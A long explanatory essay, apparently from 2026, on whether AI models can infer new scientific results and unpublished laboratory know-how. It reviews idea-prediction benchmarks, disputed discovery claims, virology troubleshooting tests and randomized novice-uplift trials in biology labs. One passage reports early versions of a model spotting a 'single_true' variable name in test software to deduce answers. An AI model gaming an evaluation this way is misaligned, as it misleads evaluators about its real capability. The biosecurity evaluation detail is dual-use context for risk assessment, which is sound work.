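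Even an imperfect ranking can save a lot of work. Suppose a system produces 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10 are true, and a laboratory can test 20. If the laboratory picks at random, it would find 0.2 true ones on average. If it uses a ranking that makes each pick eight times as likely to be true, it would find 1.6.

The last step is to *test* the remaining candidates by proof, simulation or experiment. Proof works in mathematics. Simulation is fast, but it can be a poor substitute for measurement. Tshitoyan and colleagues compared two rankings of 83 materials with laboratory measurements, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The ranking based on power factors that physicists had calculated scored 0.31, and the ranking from word embeddings scored 0.59. The embeddings may have had an unfair advantage, since these materials had already been measured and some abstracts may have described the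 good ones favorably. But the low score of the calculations shows why a result that succeeds in simulation still needs to be confirmed by experiment.

Experiments are slower, though software can choose them well. King's robot Adam, which studied yeast genes in the 2000s, worked with several rival hypotheses at once. It picked experiments that would distinguish between them, ran them with laboratory robots, and then revised the probability of each hypothesis. Adam's discoveries therefore depended on new evidence as well as reasoning.

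### Predicting the next paper

In *GIANTS*, He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured the combining step by itself. They gave models summaries of two papers and asked for the main idea of a later paper that built on both. Another model compared each answer with the real idea and scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 3 or 4 means the answer shares the topic but misses the idea, 5 or 6 means a partial match that lacks at least one central element, and 7 or 8 means a strong match.

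| Model | Average score on 7,504 papers |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.75 |
| GIANTS-4B | 5.97 |

GIANTS-4B is a version of the small open model Qwen3-4B. The researchers trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for ideas similar to the real one. They used only papers about language processing, yet the model also improved in physics, biology and economics. This suggests it learned something general about how papers combine earlier work, though it may also have learned to phrase ideas so that a judge recognises them. Two human annotators compared 30 pairs of answers and usually found the trained model's answer closer to the real idea, but its average score was still below a strong match.

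The test makes the problem easier by supplying the right two papers. If a field has 1,000 relevant papers, there are 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 possible pairs, so supplying the right pair gives the model about 19 bits of information. He-Yueya and colleagues acknowledge that their test leaves out the choice of papers. But the test is too strict when a model proposes a good idea that nobody has published, because that idea gets a low score.

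Contamination is also possible. The test papers came out after July 2023, the cutoff for the researchers' own training examples, but Qwen3 and both Gemini models were released in 2025 and could already have been trained on many of those papers. If so, it did not help them much, since all three scored below 5.

Models do better when they only have to recognise a result. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), Luo and colleagues showed models and neuroscientists two versions of an abstract, one real and one with altered findings. The models picked the real one about 81% of the time and the experts about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Choosing between two results requires at most one bit of information, far less than writing the result down. But a model that chooses well could still help someone who has narrowed a design to two options.

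*Prescience*, a 2026 benchmark that He-Yueya and colleagues discuss, breaks scientific forecasting into more steps. Models must predict which researchers will work together, which earlier papers they will build on, what they will contribute and how much influence that contribution will have. GIANTS skips the second step, which is where Wren's search got lost among thousands of candidates.

### The phage tails

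A scientist with an unpublished discovery can use it to test a model, because no model should have seen the answer. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London did this with Google's AI co-scientist. They had spent years studying certain pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria, and wanted to know how nearly identical pieces ended up in different species. They had found that these pieces build their own shells but take tails from various bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The tail determines which bacteria a piece can enter. In 2025 the team gave the system the question and some background, and within two days it ranked the same explanation first.

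New Scientist then reported that the team had published a paper in 2023 on how these elements take phage tails, and that the system had been given it. At the time, the scientists thought the elements could use only tails from phages in the same cell, which they later found was wrong. Penadés told the magazine that all the pieces had been published separately and that the system had put them together.

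The result is therefore a connection not yet made in the published literature, much like Swanson's, and a fairly short one. The system found it without seeing the answer, so it did more than retrieve information. It may have succeeded partly by overlooking an assumption that had held the scientists back. But the team supplied the question and a paper that contained most of the explanation, so the case shows little about whether the system could have found the problem on its own among millions of papers.

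### Anthropic's enzyme

The dispute over a discovery Anthropic announced in September 2026 is harder to settle. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that the company's Claude models found a previously unknown enzyme system with "only high-level direction from our scientists". Researchers first noticed CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, as an odd repeating pattern in DNA, and biologists later turned it into a tool for editing genes.

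Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge database of DNA sequences for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Over 21 hours, 950 copies of the model working as agents picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to 20. One agent found a repeating pattern next to the gene for one unusual enzyme. Nobody yet knows what this system does. The biologist Aaron Engelhart, who was not involved, said the results are interesting but do not demonstrate gene editing. No peer-reviewed journal had published the work.

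A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had already made essentially the same finding but had not published it. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian summary of the New York Times investigation, Mestre first found the enzymes in 2022. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude, and worried that Anthropic had used these documents to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its molecular biologists could not access them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing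 the system.

If Claude never learned from Mestre's drafts, his claim to have been first affects who gets credit but doesn't weaken the evidence that Claude inferred the pattern. It strengthens that evidence, because an independent group had found the same pattern. The match is less of a coincidence because Mestre says both groups analysed data from the same 2022 experiment. If the drafts were in the training data, Claude may have been looking for something it had already read about. Outsiders have only the company's word on whether the drafts were included.

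Even by Anthropic's account, Claude found the pattern in a database of DNA measurements, with papers as background. This is evidence that a model can notice something new in raw data, which is a different ability from deducing it from the literature. Nobody has yet measured what the enzymes do.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

AI systems have gone much further in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When its hardest tier came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems. Epoch's corrections addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The people who wrote the problems know the answers, so the score measures whether a model can derive a difficult result, not whether it can find a new one.

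The Erdős problems test that more directly, although some that looked open turned out to have forgotten solutions.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They came from the unreleased model behind the company's claim a month earlier about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. One of the most ambitious manuscripts gives a proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, for one special class of shapes. The Next Web reported that the release did not follow the standard procedure.

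A Lean proof shows that the conclusion follows from the definitions. A mathematician still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended problem and that nobody has proved it already. Scripps News compares Mestre's complaint with claims that mathematicians made after OpenAI announced that it had solved a long-standing problem. Outside mathematicians have had little time to examine the 722 manuscripts, and the total doesn't indicate how many are new or important.

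If a good share of these results turn out to be correct, they will be the best evidence so far that a model can extrapolate well beyond what it has read. But they would all be derivable from facts the model already had, so it was missing only the argument that connects those facts.

### Why proofs come faster than measurements

Mathematics moves quickly mainly because results are quick to check. Suppose one in every 1,000 of a model's attempts is right. If a computer can check a proof in one second, it can check 1,000 attempts in about 17 minutes. The fish oil trial took 17 weeks and 32 patients. Running 1,000 such trials one after another would take about 327 years, and running them all at once would take 32,000 patients. A model that is usually wrong can therefore be very productive in mathematics but nearly useless in medicine.

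Reinforcement learning is also easier when results are easy to check, because a proof checker can score every attempt, whereas a drug trial can't. Where checking is hard, developers could use another model's scores as the reward, as He-Yueya and colleagues did, but the model then learns to produce work that resembles published science, which is a weaker goal than being correct.

Mistakes are also easier to find in a formal proof, because the computer catches each one at the step where it occurs. In a long chain of reasoning about a material or an organism, a mistake may show up only when somebody makes the material or organism and it fails, and it may still be unclear which step was wrong.

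A single academic subject can include both problems whose answers can be checked by reasoning or computation and problems that need physical experiments. Software engineers can test most programs immediately, so much of computing is closer to mathematics than to medicine. Other engineers can check some designs by calculation, but some depend on how a real casting cools. A model's success in mathematics is therefore good evidence about how it will do on the parts of a technical problem that reasoning can check, but weak evidence about the rest.

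### Models that read DNA

Evo 1 and Evo 2, from the Arc Institute and Stanford University, are the DNA counterparts of the protein language models used in the filtering experiments. They treat DNA as text written in four letters and learn to predict the next letter.

Hindustan Times reports that researchers used these models to write complete genomes for bacteriophages. The team tried about 300 designs, and 16 became working phages that infected and killed the bacterium *E. coli*. A random sequence of that length would have essentially no chance of working, so the models had learned a great deal about what makes a phage genome function. But nobody could tell from the models' output alone which designs would work, so the team had to make and test them all.

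Evo can produce sequences that no text describes because it was trained on genomes. Every natural genome comes from an organism whose ancestors survived, so a collection of genomes is a record of billions of years of trials. It includes patterns that no biologist has noticed or written about. A text model can learn only what people put into words, plus any sequences in its corpus. The success of sequence models is therefore poor evidence that a text model could infer the same designs from the literature. This difference in training data also explains why developers filter the data for the two kinds of model separately.

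A text model can reach some of this knowledge by operating specialised models. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes how Claude designed small proteins that bind to a chosen target, as many medicines do. Claude used machine-learning models of the kind biologists already use to design such proteins and predict which will bind. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports success on 14 of 15 targets. Depending on the set-up, 22% to 35% of the designs bound, compared with the 10% to 15% that Anthropic calls typical. Anthropic published the figures itself, though two outside laboratories did the testing.

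The knowledge of protein shapes in such a system comes largely from the specialised design models. Claude chooses tools, runs them, compares the results and tries again, which an experienced protein engineer would otherwise do. Filtering protein science out of Claude's training data would not remove anything from the design models it calls on.

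## Do models have practical know-how that was never published?

A new result in biology or materials science still has to work in a laboratory, where experiments often fail for reasons that no paper mentions, as happened to the laser builders Harry Collins studied. A model trained on text should be more likely to lack this practical knowledge than any other technical knowledge, so several organisations have written tests for it, mostly in biology. Leading models now beat individual experts on most of these tests.

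### Writing a question that a search engine can't answer

The questions have to come from people who do the work. To test know-how about halvite, an evaluator might ask a foundry worker to recall a casting that went wrong for a reason he had learned only from experience. He describes the mould, the metal and the crack for the question, and writes down what he would change as the answer. A second foundry worker, who doesn't know who wrote the question, checks the answer. Someone with no foundry experience then tries to find the answer online, and if she succeeds, the evaluator discards the question. Finally, foundry workers who have never seen the questions take the test, so the evaluator can compare a model's score with theirs.

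The second founder's check guards against local superstition, and the online search removes facts that are easy to look up, but neither step examines the model's training corpus. An outsider may not know which words to search for, or the search engine may rank a thesis or old forum post containing the answer too low for her to see. A question can therefore pass the search even if someone has written down the answer.

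### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known test of this kind comes from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics. For SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists with an average of nearly six years of research experience contributed more than 500 questions, drawn from their own laboratory work, about experiments that had gone wrong. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio dropped the questions non-experts could answer by searching the web. This left 322 questions, of which 221 include an image. The test focuses on dual-use methods, but SecureBio left out a small amount of material it considered too hazardous.

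Each question describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements. To get any credit, the test-taker must select every true statement and no false ones. Guessing rarely works, since four statements allow 2^4 = 16 possible answers and ten allow 2^10 = 1,024.

This rule also makes differences in skill look larger. If someone judges each statement correctly with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of getting all n right is

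score = p^n

A person who is right about each of five statements 74% of the time gets all five right about 22% of the time (0.74^5). Someone who is right about each one 90% of the time gets all five right about 59% of the time.

SecureBio had 36 virologists answer questions in their stated areas of expertise. They averaged 22.1%, even with internet access, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. In spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had already passed the median expert in February 2024, before developers began training models to reason at length.

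Scores have risen more slowly since then. SecureBio measured 52.0% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, higher than any of the human experts scored. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, published in May, gives a range of 55% to 61% for the latest models. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported 55.8% for Astra in the company's own tests and 57.8% in SecureBio's, the highest score SecureBio had observed. The 61% therefore probably came from another tester or a different set-up.

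Small differences between these scores may not mean much. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a set of 350 questions instead of 322, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one with 279. Evaluators also treat refusals differently. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and refuses 20. Its plain score is 50%. SecureBio leaves out the refused questions, which gives 50 ÷ 80, or 62.5%. OpenAI's adjusted score counts every refusal as a correct answer, which gives 70%. OpenAI intends this as an upper limit, because a model may refuse questions it could not have answered.

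### Protocols from private notebooks

OpenAI uses the virology test alongside three others. For one of these, *TroubleshootingBench*, scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 procedures they had personally used in the lab. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several of its steps significantly. They then wrote three questions about each procedure, introducing a realistic mistake and describing the failure that followed. The test-taker has to explain the problem in a short written answer.

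OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific developed another set, with 60 multiple-choice questions. They meant the answers to be available only to people who had tried the procedure themselves or could ask someone in the field. Neither organisation has published the questions. The last test, *ProtocolQA*, uses well-known published procedures with glaring errors added.

| Test | Expert baseline | GPT-6 Astra | Refusals counted as correct |
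|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |

For three of the tests, the baseline is the score of an expert who did better than about 80% of the others. For the tacit knowledge set, it is the score of an imaginary expert who always gives the most common expert answer.

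The tacit knowledge result depends heavily on refusals. Astra's two scores correspond to about 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 mistakes. It correctly answered about 86% of the questions it attempted, which is above the baseline, but it may have refused some of the harder ones.

Astra did better than the expert baseline on procedures that had never been online and worse on published ones. If it mainly relied on remembering documents, we might expect the opposite. But the experts themselves did worse on the unpublished procedures than on the published ones, and different people wrote the two tests and set the two baselines. The comparison therefore only gives us a reason to doubt that recall explains all of Astra's performance.

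The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models with its own private questions, which require written answers about common laboratory problems. Experts scored 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025. A model first beat the experts in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every leading model the institute tested could. The best scores were almost 90% higher than the experts' in relative terms, which in biology would be about 83%. Models took longer to match experts at diagnosing problems from photographs, such as one of bacteria growing in a dish, but some did so in mid-2025.

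In a 2025 review of biology benchmarks by the research organisation RAND, leading models performed close to or above expert level in subjects such as molecular biology, genetics and cloning.

### A crowd of experts in the training text

SecureBio explains its result as "the wisdom of the crowd". A virologist knows the mistakes that she and her colleagues have made, while a model has been trained on papers, patents and forum posts in which thousands of people each recorded a little of their experience. An answer that seems like private knowledge to one person may be scattered across the training data. SecureBio also points out that its answer key is itself a consensus of a few virologists, so the highest scores go to whoever is best at identifying what experts in general would agree on.

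A calculation shows how far this could go. Take five virologists who are each right about a statement 74% of the time, and let them vote. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 89% of the time:

10 × 0.74³ × 0.26² + 5 × 0.74⁴ × 0.26 + 0.74⁵ ≈ 0.886

On a question with five statements, the group would score 0.886^5, or about 54%, compared with 22% for each member alone. The group's score is close to those of the 2026 models. Real virologists share some of their training and therefore some of their mistakes, so a real group would gain less. Still, a model could reach such a score by combining what many humans have written, without understanding viruses better than any human does.

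This explanation supports the argument that much tacit knowledge has been written down in pieces. But SecureBio inferred the explanation from the scores and did not trace any answer to its sources.

### Did the model look it up, work it out or spot a clue?

A model may answer one of these questions correctly because it saw the answer in an obscure document, picked up a clue from the question's wording, or inferred the answer from similar cases. Only the last would show that the model had inferred practical know-how it was never taught. For example, even if no document explains why halvite castings crack, a model might infer the reason from hundreds of documents describing cracks in bronze and brass that went away when founders cooled the metal more slowly.

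The obvious way to check whether a model could have learned an answer from an obscure document is to search its training corpus. Nobody appears to have done this for the virology test, and the highest-scoring models' corpora are private. The best substitute so far is OpenAI's use of unpublished procedures. This rules out the possibility that the model learned the answer from a page describing the exact procedure, but it could still have learned it from a page that gives the same advice for a similar procedure.

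To test for inference from similar cases, an evaluator could change a question so that the usual advice becomes wrong. The halvite casting question, for example, might mention that the cracks got worse when the foundry slowed the cooling. A model that reasons from the details should change its answer, while one that repeats what usually works for metals would still recommend slow cooling. TroubleshootingBench does use altered versions of published procedures, but OpenAI does not appear to have compared a model's answers to the altered and original versions. An evaluator could also filter a whole field's papers out of a training corpus and see whether a model trained on the rest could still troubleshoot experiments in that field. The filtering studies described earlier used questions about scientific facts instead.

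Checking for clues in the format is easier. The evaluator can show a model only the answer options and measure how often it answers correctly, as O'Brien and colleagues did with the WMDP-Bio questions. Nobody appears to have published this check for the virology test. Its strict scoring offers some protection, but a model could still learn that experts tend to write false statements in more absolute terms than true ones.

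OpenAI has found a clue of this kind in another test. It gave models five candidate proteins and asked which ones would bind to a target. It didn't tell them that exactly one would, but some early versions of Astra worked this out from a variable in the test software whose name included "single_true". The clue doesn't seem to have helped the final version, which scored zero. But the researchers could easily have missed it if they hadn't read the models' reasoning.

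Models beat the expert baselines on TroubleshootingBench and the UK institute's questions, which require written answers, so clues in multiple-choice options can't explain the whole pattern. But written answers are harder to grade, and a grader might give too much credit to one that sounds right. The UK institute uses language models as graders and describes checking the graders' quality as a significant part of its work.

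### Answers that nobody had published

The cleanest way to rule out memory is to ask about unpublished work. SecureBio's staff did this informally with GPT-5.5. They gave it a research aim and a set of samples and asked for a series of experiments. Its proposals largely matched a study that the scientists had carried out but not yet published. As with the phage tails, the people asking had already narrowed the problem. The match shows that the model can plan like a trained researcher, but not that it could predict the results.

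OpenAI has tested prediction separately. A company called Velocity Bio measured how 411 small changes to a human protein, SHP2, affect its activity, and did not publish the results. OpenAI gave Astra about half of the measurements and asked it to predict the rest. The score, called R², compares the model's errors with those of someone who always guesses the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) ÷ (sum of the squared errors from guessing the average)

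A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. Astra scored 0.40, meaning its squared error was 40% lower than that from guessing the average. OpenAI had provisionally set 0.60 as its threshold for concern.

This is a different skill from troubleshooting, and OpenAI gives no score for human experts, so we can't tell whether 0.40 is good. But the result fits the distinction between facts that the literature implies and facts that nobody has measured. Many people have seen experiments fail in similar ways, and some have written about it, but nobody had seen the effect of a particular change to SHP2 until someone measured it. Astra did have an advantage over a model working from text alone, because it could learn from the other half of the measurements.

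SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports similar evidence from another set of tests. Models did best, and better than experts, on well-documented tasks that mostly involved writing code. They came closer to the human level on tasks that required biological creativity.

### Few experts and disputed answers

The human baselines come from small groups: 36 virologists for the virology test, 19 scientists for ProtocolQA and 12 for TroubleshootingBench. With 12 people, the 80th percentile depends mainly on the second- and third-best scorers, so replacing one of them could change it noticeably.

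Experts also usually answer only some of the questions. An extreme example comes from SecureBio's *World Class Bio*, a set of 96 written-answer questions about knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. GPT-5.5 did better than every expert except one, who had answered just two questions. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 68% and beat all the experts, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. It is fair to give specialists questions from their own field, since that is where they would be most useful. But the models were compared with individuals, and a virologist with a failed experiment would normally ask her colleagues. The Hindustan Times article makes a more relevant, if less dramatic, comparison by putting the latest models on a par with teams of top virologists.

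Experts in the subject score 22% on the test, which a critic might also take as a sign that the test is flawed. Strict scoring explains part of the low score, because experts could judge most individual statements correctly and still score 22%. Images don't seem to be the main problem, since the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the experts' score on the text-only questions as 21.1%. The questions may also reflect habits that differ between laboratories. SecureBio used expert review to guard against this, but it acknowledges that models' answers consistently differed from the answer key in a few cases, and that it is unclear how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard.

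Disputed answers can also stop scores from rising. OpenAI thinks TroubleshootingBench and its tacit knowledge set may be *saturated*, meaning that they no longer separate strong models from stronger ones, and it is considering retiring both. A test can be saturated even when the best models get only about half of it right, because flawed questions lower the highest achievable score. If 30% of the questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer in the key, a perfect test-taker would get only around 70%. Even FrontierMath needed many corrections, and wrong answers are much easier to detect in mathematics than in virology.

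Some of OpenAI's results look like noise. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly lower than its predecessor on TroubleshootingBench, and Terra, a cheaper and generally weaker version of Sol, scored highest of the three GPT-5.6 models on the tacit knowledge set. SecureBio now posts its scores on a public dashboard, partly to see when a test stops being informative. Scores on its virology test were still rising slowly in September 2026.

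### Describing a failed experiment

None of these tests involves laboratory work. OpenAI says that laboratory studies could change its assessment. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, say it "remains an open question" how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk. Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times that producing a virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping.

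The questions also give the model a description that a beginner might not be able to write. A foundry worker who recalls a cracked casting includes the temperature of the mould because he knows it matters, but a beginner with the same crack might report only the colour of the metal. SecureBio accepts part of this objection, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can take a beginner to the point where he gets stuck, and that its questions cover the problems at which virologists expect people to get stuck. That is a reasonable answer for someone who knows that something has gone wrong and can photograph it clearly, but it is less convincing for someone who doesn't notice the mistake until three steps later. A model can ask for missing details, but these tests give it a complete description and no chance to ask.

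Asking experts for questions has another limit that more careful reviewing can't remove. A virologist can write a question about a mistake only if she eventually worked out what the mistake was. So the tests measure only know-how that someone can put into words, even if no one had published it. For example, the scientists who unknowingly copied the right lead length from a working laser couldn't have written a question about it.

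## Do people with a model outperform people with the internet?

A practical trial can include mistakes that no expert would think to put in a question, because a beginner's error can kill the cells in a dish even if nobody has ever described it. Researchers have therefore given beginners laboratory tasks, let only some of them use a language model, and compared the results. In the largest such trial, people with models did not clearly do better than people with only the internet. But when beginners in other studies answered biology questions on a computer, those with models did much better than those without.

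### How a trial isolates what the model adds

Suppose 100 people who have never worked in a foundry each have a week to cast a halvite bell, and half of them choose to use a model. If 20 of the model users succeed and only 10 of the others do, the model may have helped, or the people who chose it may have been more determined. If the organisers instead assign people to the two groups at random, each group will have roughly the same number of determined people, so any remaining difference comes from the model or from luck.

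Both the group with a model and the comparison group need internet access. If the comparison group had nothing, the trial would measure how much a model helps compared with no help at all, and a few online videos might have helped just as much. The organisers also have to keep the comparison group from using models, which is hard now that search engines put model-written summaries above their results.

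The organisers also have to choose what to score. A finished bell is a demanding measure because it depends on every step. Counting the steps each person completes gives more information, but someone who completes nine steps out of ten still has no bell. The organisers should announce their measure in advance so that they can't pick the most favourable one afterwards. The judges should not know who used a model.

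Finally, the trial needs enough people. Its *statistical power* is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. A trial with too few people has low power, so it often misses real effects.

The first well-known studies of biological uplift were both published in 2024, and both scored written work. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, RAND) compared attack plans that teams wrote with and without a model. *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-aided Biological Threat Creation* (Patwardhan and colleagues, OpenAI) made the same comparison using answers to questions about the stages of an attack. Neither study found a statistically significant advantage for people with a model, and neither involved laboratory work.

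### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran a much more demanding trial in summer 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Half were from biology-related fields, so many were new to laboratory work but not to biology.

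The tasks represented the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used materials that do not cause disease. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a harmless virus. The participants also had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately and work out how much RNA a sample contained. The organisers told them the goals but gave them no instructions, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

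Researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group with models and the internet, and 76 to a group with only the internet. The first group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the study ended. Everyone had four hours of training in using models before learning their group. Staff mixed the two groups' samples under code names, so the scientists who assessed them did not know who had used a model.

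Only 4 of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. The summary by Active Site gives the results for each task:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

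The best evidence that models helped comes from the cell-growing task. If models made no difference, chance would produce a gap in their favour at least as large as the one observed about 6% of the time. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the model group succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the internet group. Under the same assumption, chance would produce a gap at least that large 2.5% of the time. But Hong and colleagues tested several tasks and two sets of participants without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes one such result less surprising.

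They also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on every step except the last one in assembling DNA. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has usually completed the first four, so a few capable people can put their group ahead on many steps at once. Still, a statistical analysis of how far people got in each task estimated the probability that models helped at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

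### What nine successes can tell us

Hong and colleagues had planned for many more successes. They expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish the core tasks. For two groups of n people with success rates p₁ and p₂, the typical error in the measured difference is

standard error = √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) ÷ n + p₂ × (1 − p₂) ÷ n)

With the expected rates and 75 people in each group, this is about 7 percentage points. The expected difference was about 22 points, three times as large, so the trial had a 90% chance of detecting it.

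The actual success rates were so low that the trial could detect only a very large relative improvement. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the improvement. If models had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%.

Luck could easily hide a real effect in a trial of this size. If a beginner's true chance of finishing were 4% with the internet and 8% with models, the model group would still have no more successes than the internet group about 18% of the time. The estimate also depends on very few people. If two more people with models had finished and two fewer without them, the result would have been 6 against 3, and models would have appeared to double the success rate.

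The people who finished all three core tasks were probably unusually capable. If success at each task had been independent of success at the others, the rates in the table imply that about 2% of the model group and 1.2% of the internet group would have finished all three. The actual rates were higher, partly because people had to grow cells before they could try to produce a virus, and probably also because the same capable people did well at every task. The result may therefore depend on which group happened to get one or two more of these people.

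Hong and colleagues express the main result as a risk ratio, the success rate with models divided by the rate without. It was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by about three quarters to models multiplying it by about 2.6.

To get a more precise estimate, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that access to language models makes a beginner 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that models help at about 85%. They also estimated that a beginner with access is 1.32 times as likely to finish all three core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

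The researchers chose this analysis after seeing that their planned one had too few successes to work with. It also treats success at one task as partial evidence about the others, which is reasonable if models help with laboratory work in general, but less so if they help people grow cells and mislead them about DNA. The 1.42 is therefore best read as a rough average. The trial does give fairly good evidence against a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase, for beginners like these using mid-2025 models.

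Even this result surprised people who study the subject. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would finish. The virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30% and 40%. People with a record of accurate forecasting were the most accurate, but they still predicted that models would double the success rate.

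### Ten people at Los Alamos

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory had already run a small pilot, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory spent about three days trying to get bacteria to make a harmless protein. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three people with the model succeeded on the first attempt, as did one without it.

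A difference this large could easily be luck. If the model made no difference and four of the ten people were going to succeed in either group, a random split would put at least three of those four in the model group about 26% of the time. The experimenters also helped people who got stuck and allowed a second attempt. They report that four of the five people with the model and three of the five without it had succeeded by the end, but their description of the second attempts gives a total of only two without it. They present the study as a test of method and say it was too small to give statistically significant results.

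The pilot is more useful for its observations. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The text-based o1 seemed to fix this, but people complained that reading its long answers slowed down the work.

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing a task that almost nobody can complete without a model, because otherwise there is little room for improvement. But if almost nobody can complete it with a model either, as happened in Active Site's trial, there is little to compare. They also recommend splitting a procedure into stages and letting everyone attempt each one, even after failing the one before, which avoids some of this problem. In a halvite trial, for example, someone who ruined the mould would get a good one before pouring the metal, so the organisers could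 still find out whether a model helps with pouring.

### Answering questions on a screen

The case for uplift is much stronger when people only have to produce answers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models. In the study, 57 beginners answered questions from eight biology tests, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten had no science background and answered mostly short questions, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47, who had a science background and could program, were randomly assigned to one of these two conditions and typically did one long task each.

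The paper's headline finding is that people with models were "4.16× more accurate". This is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), so it overstates the change in the number of correct answers. People without models were right about 5% of the time, which is odds of 0.05 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.219, or a success rate of 0.219 ÷ 1.219 ≈ 18%. People with models therefore still gave about three and a half times as many correct answers.

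The improvement varied a lot between tests:

| Test | Beginners, internet only | Beginners with models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| One coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | no score |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | no score |

Beginners with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. On the fourth, a test of molecular biology, the experts scored 32.5% and the beginners with models scored 25.3%.

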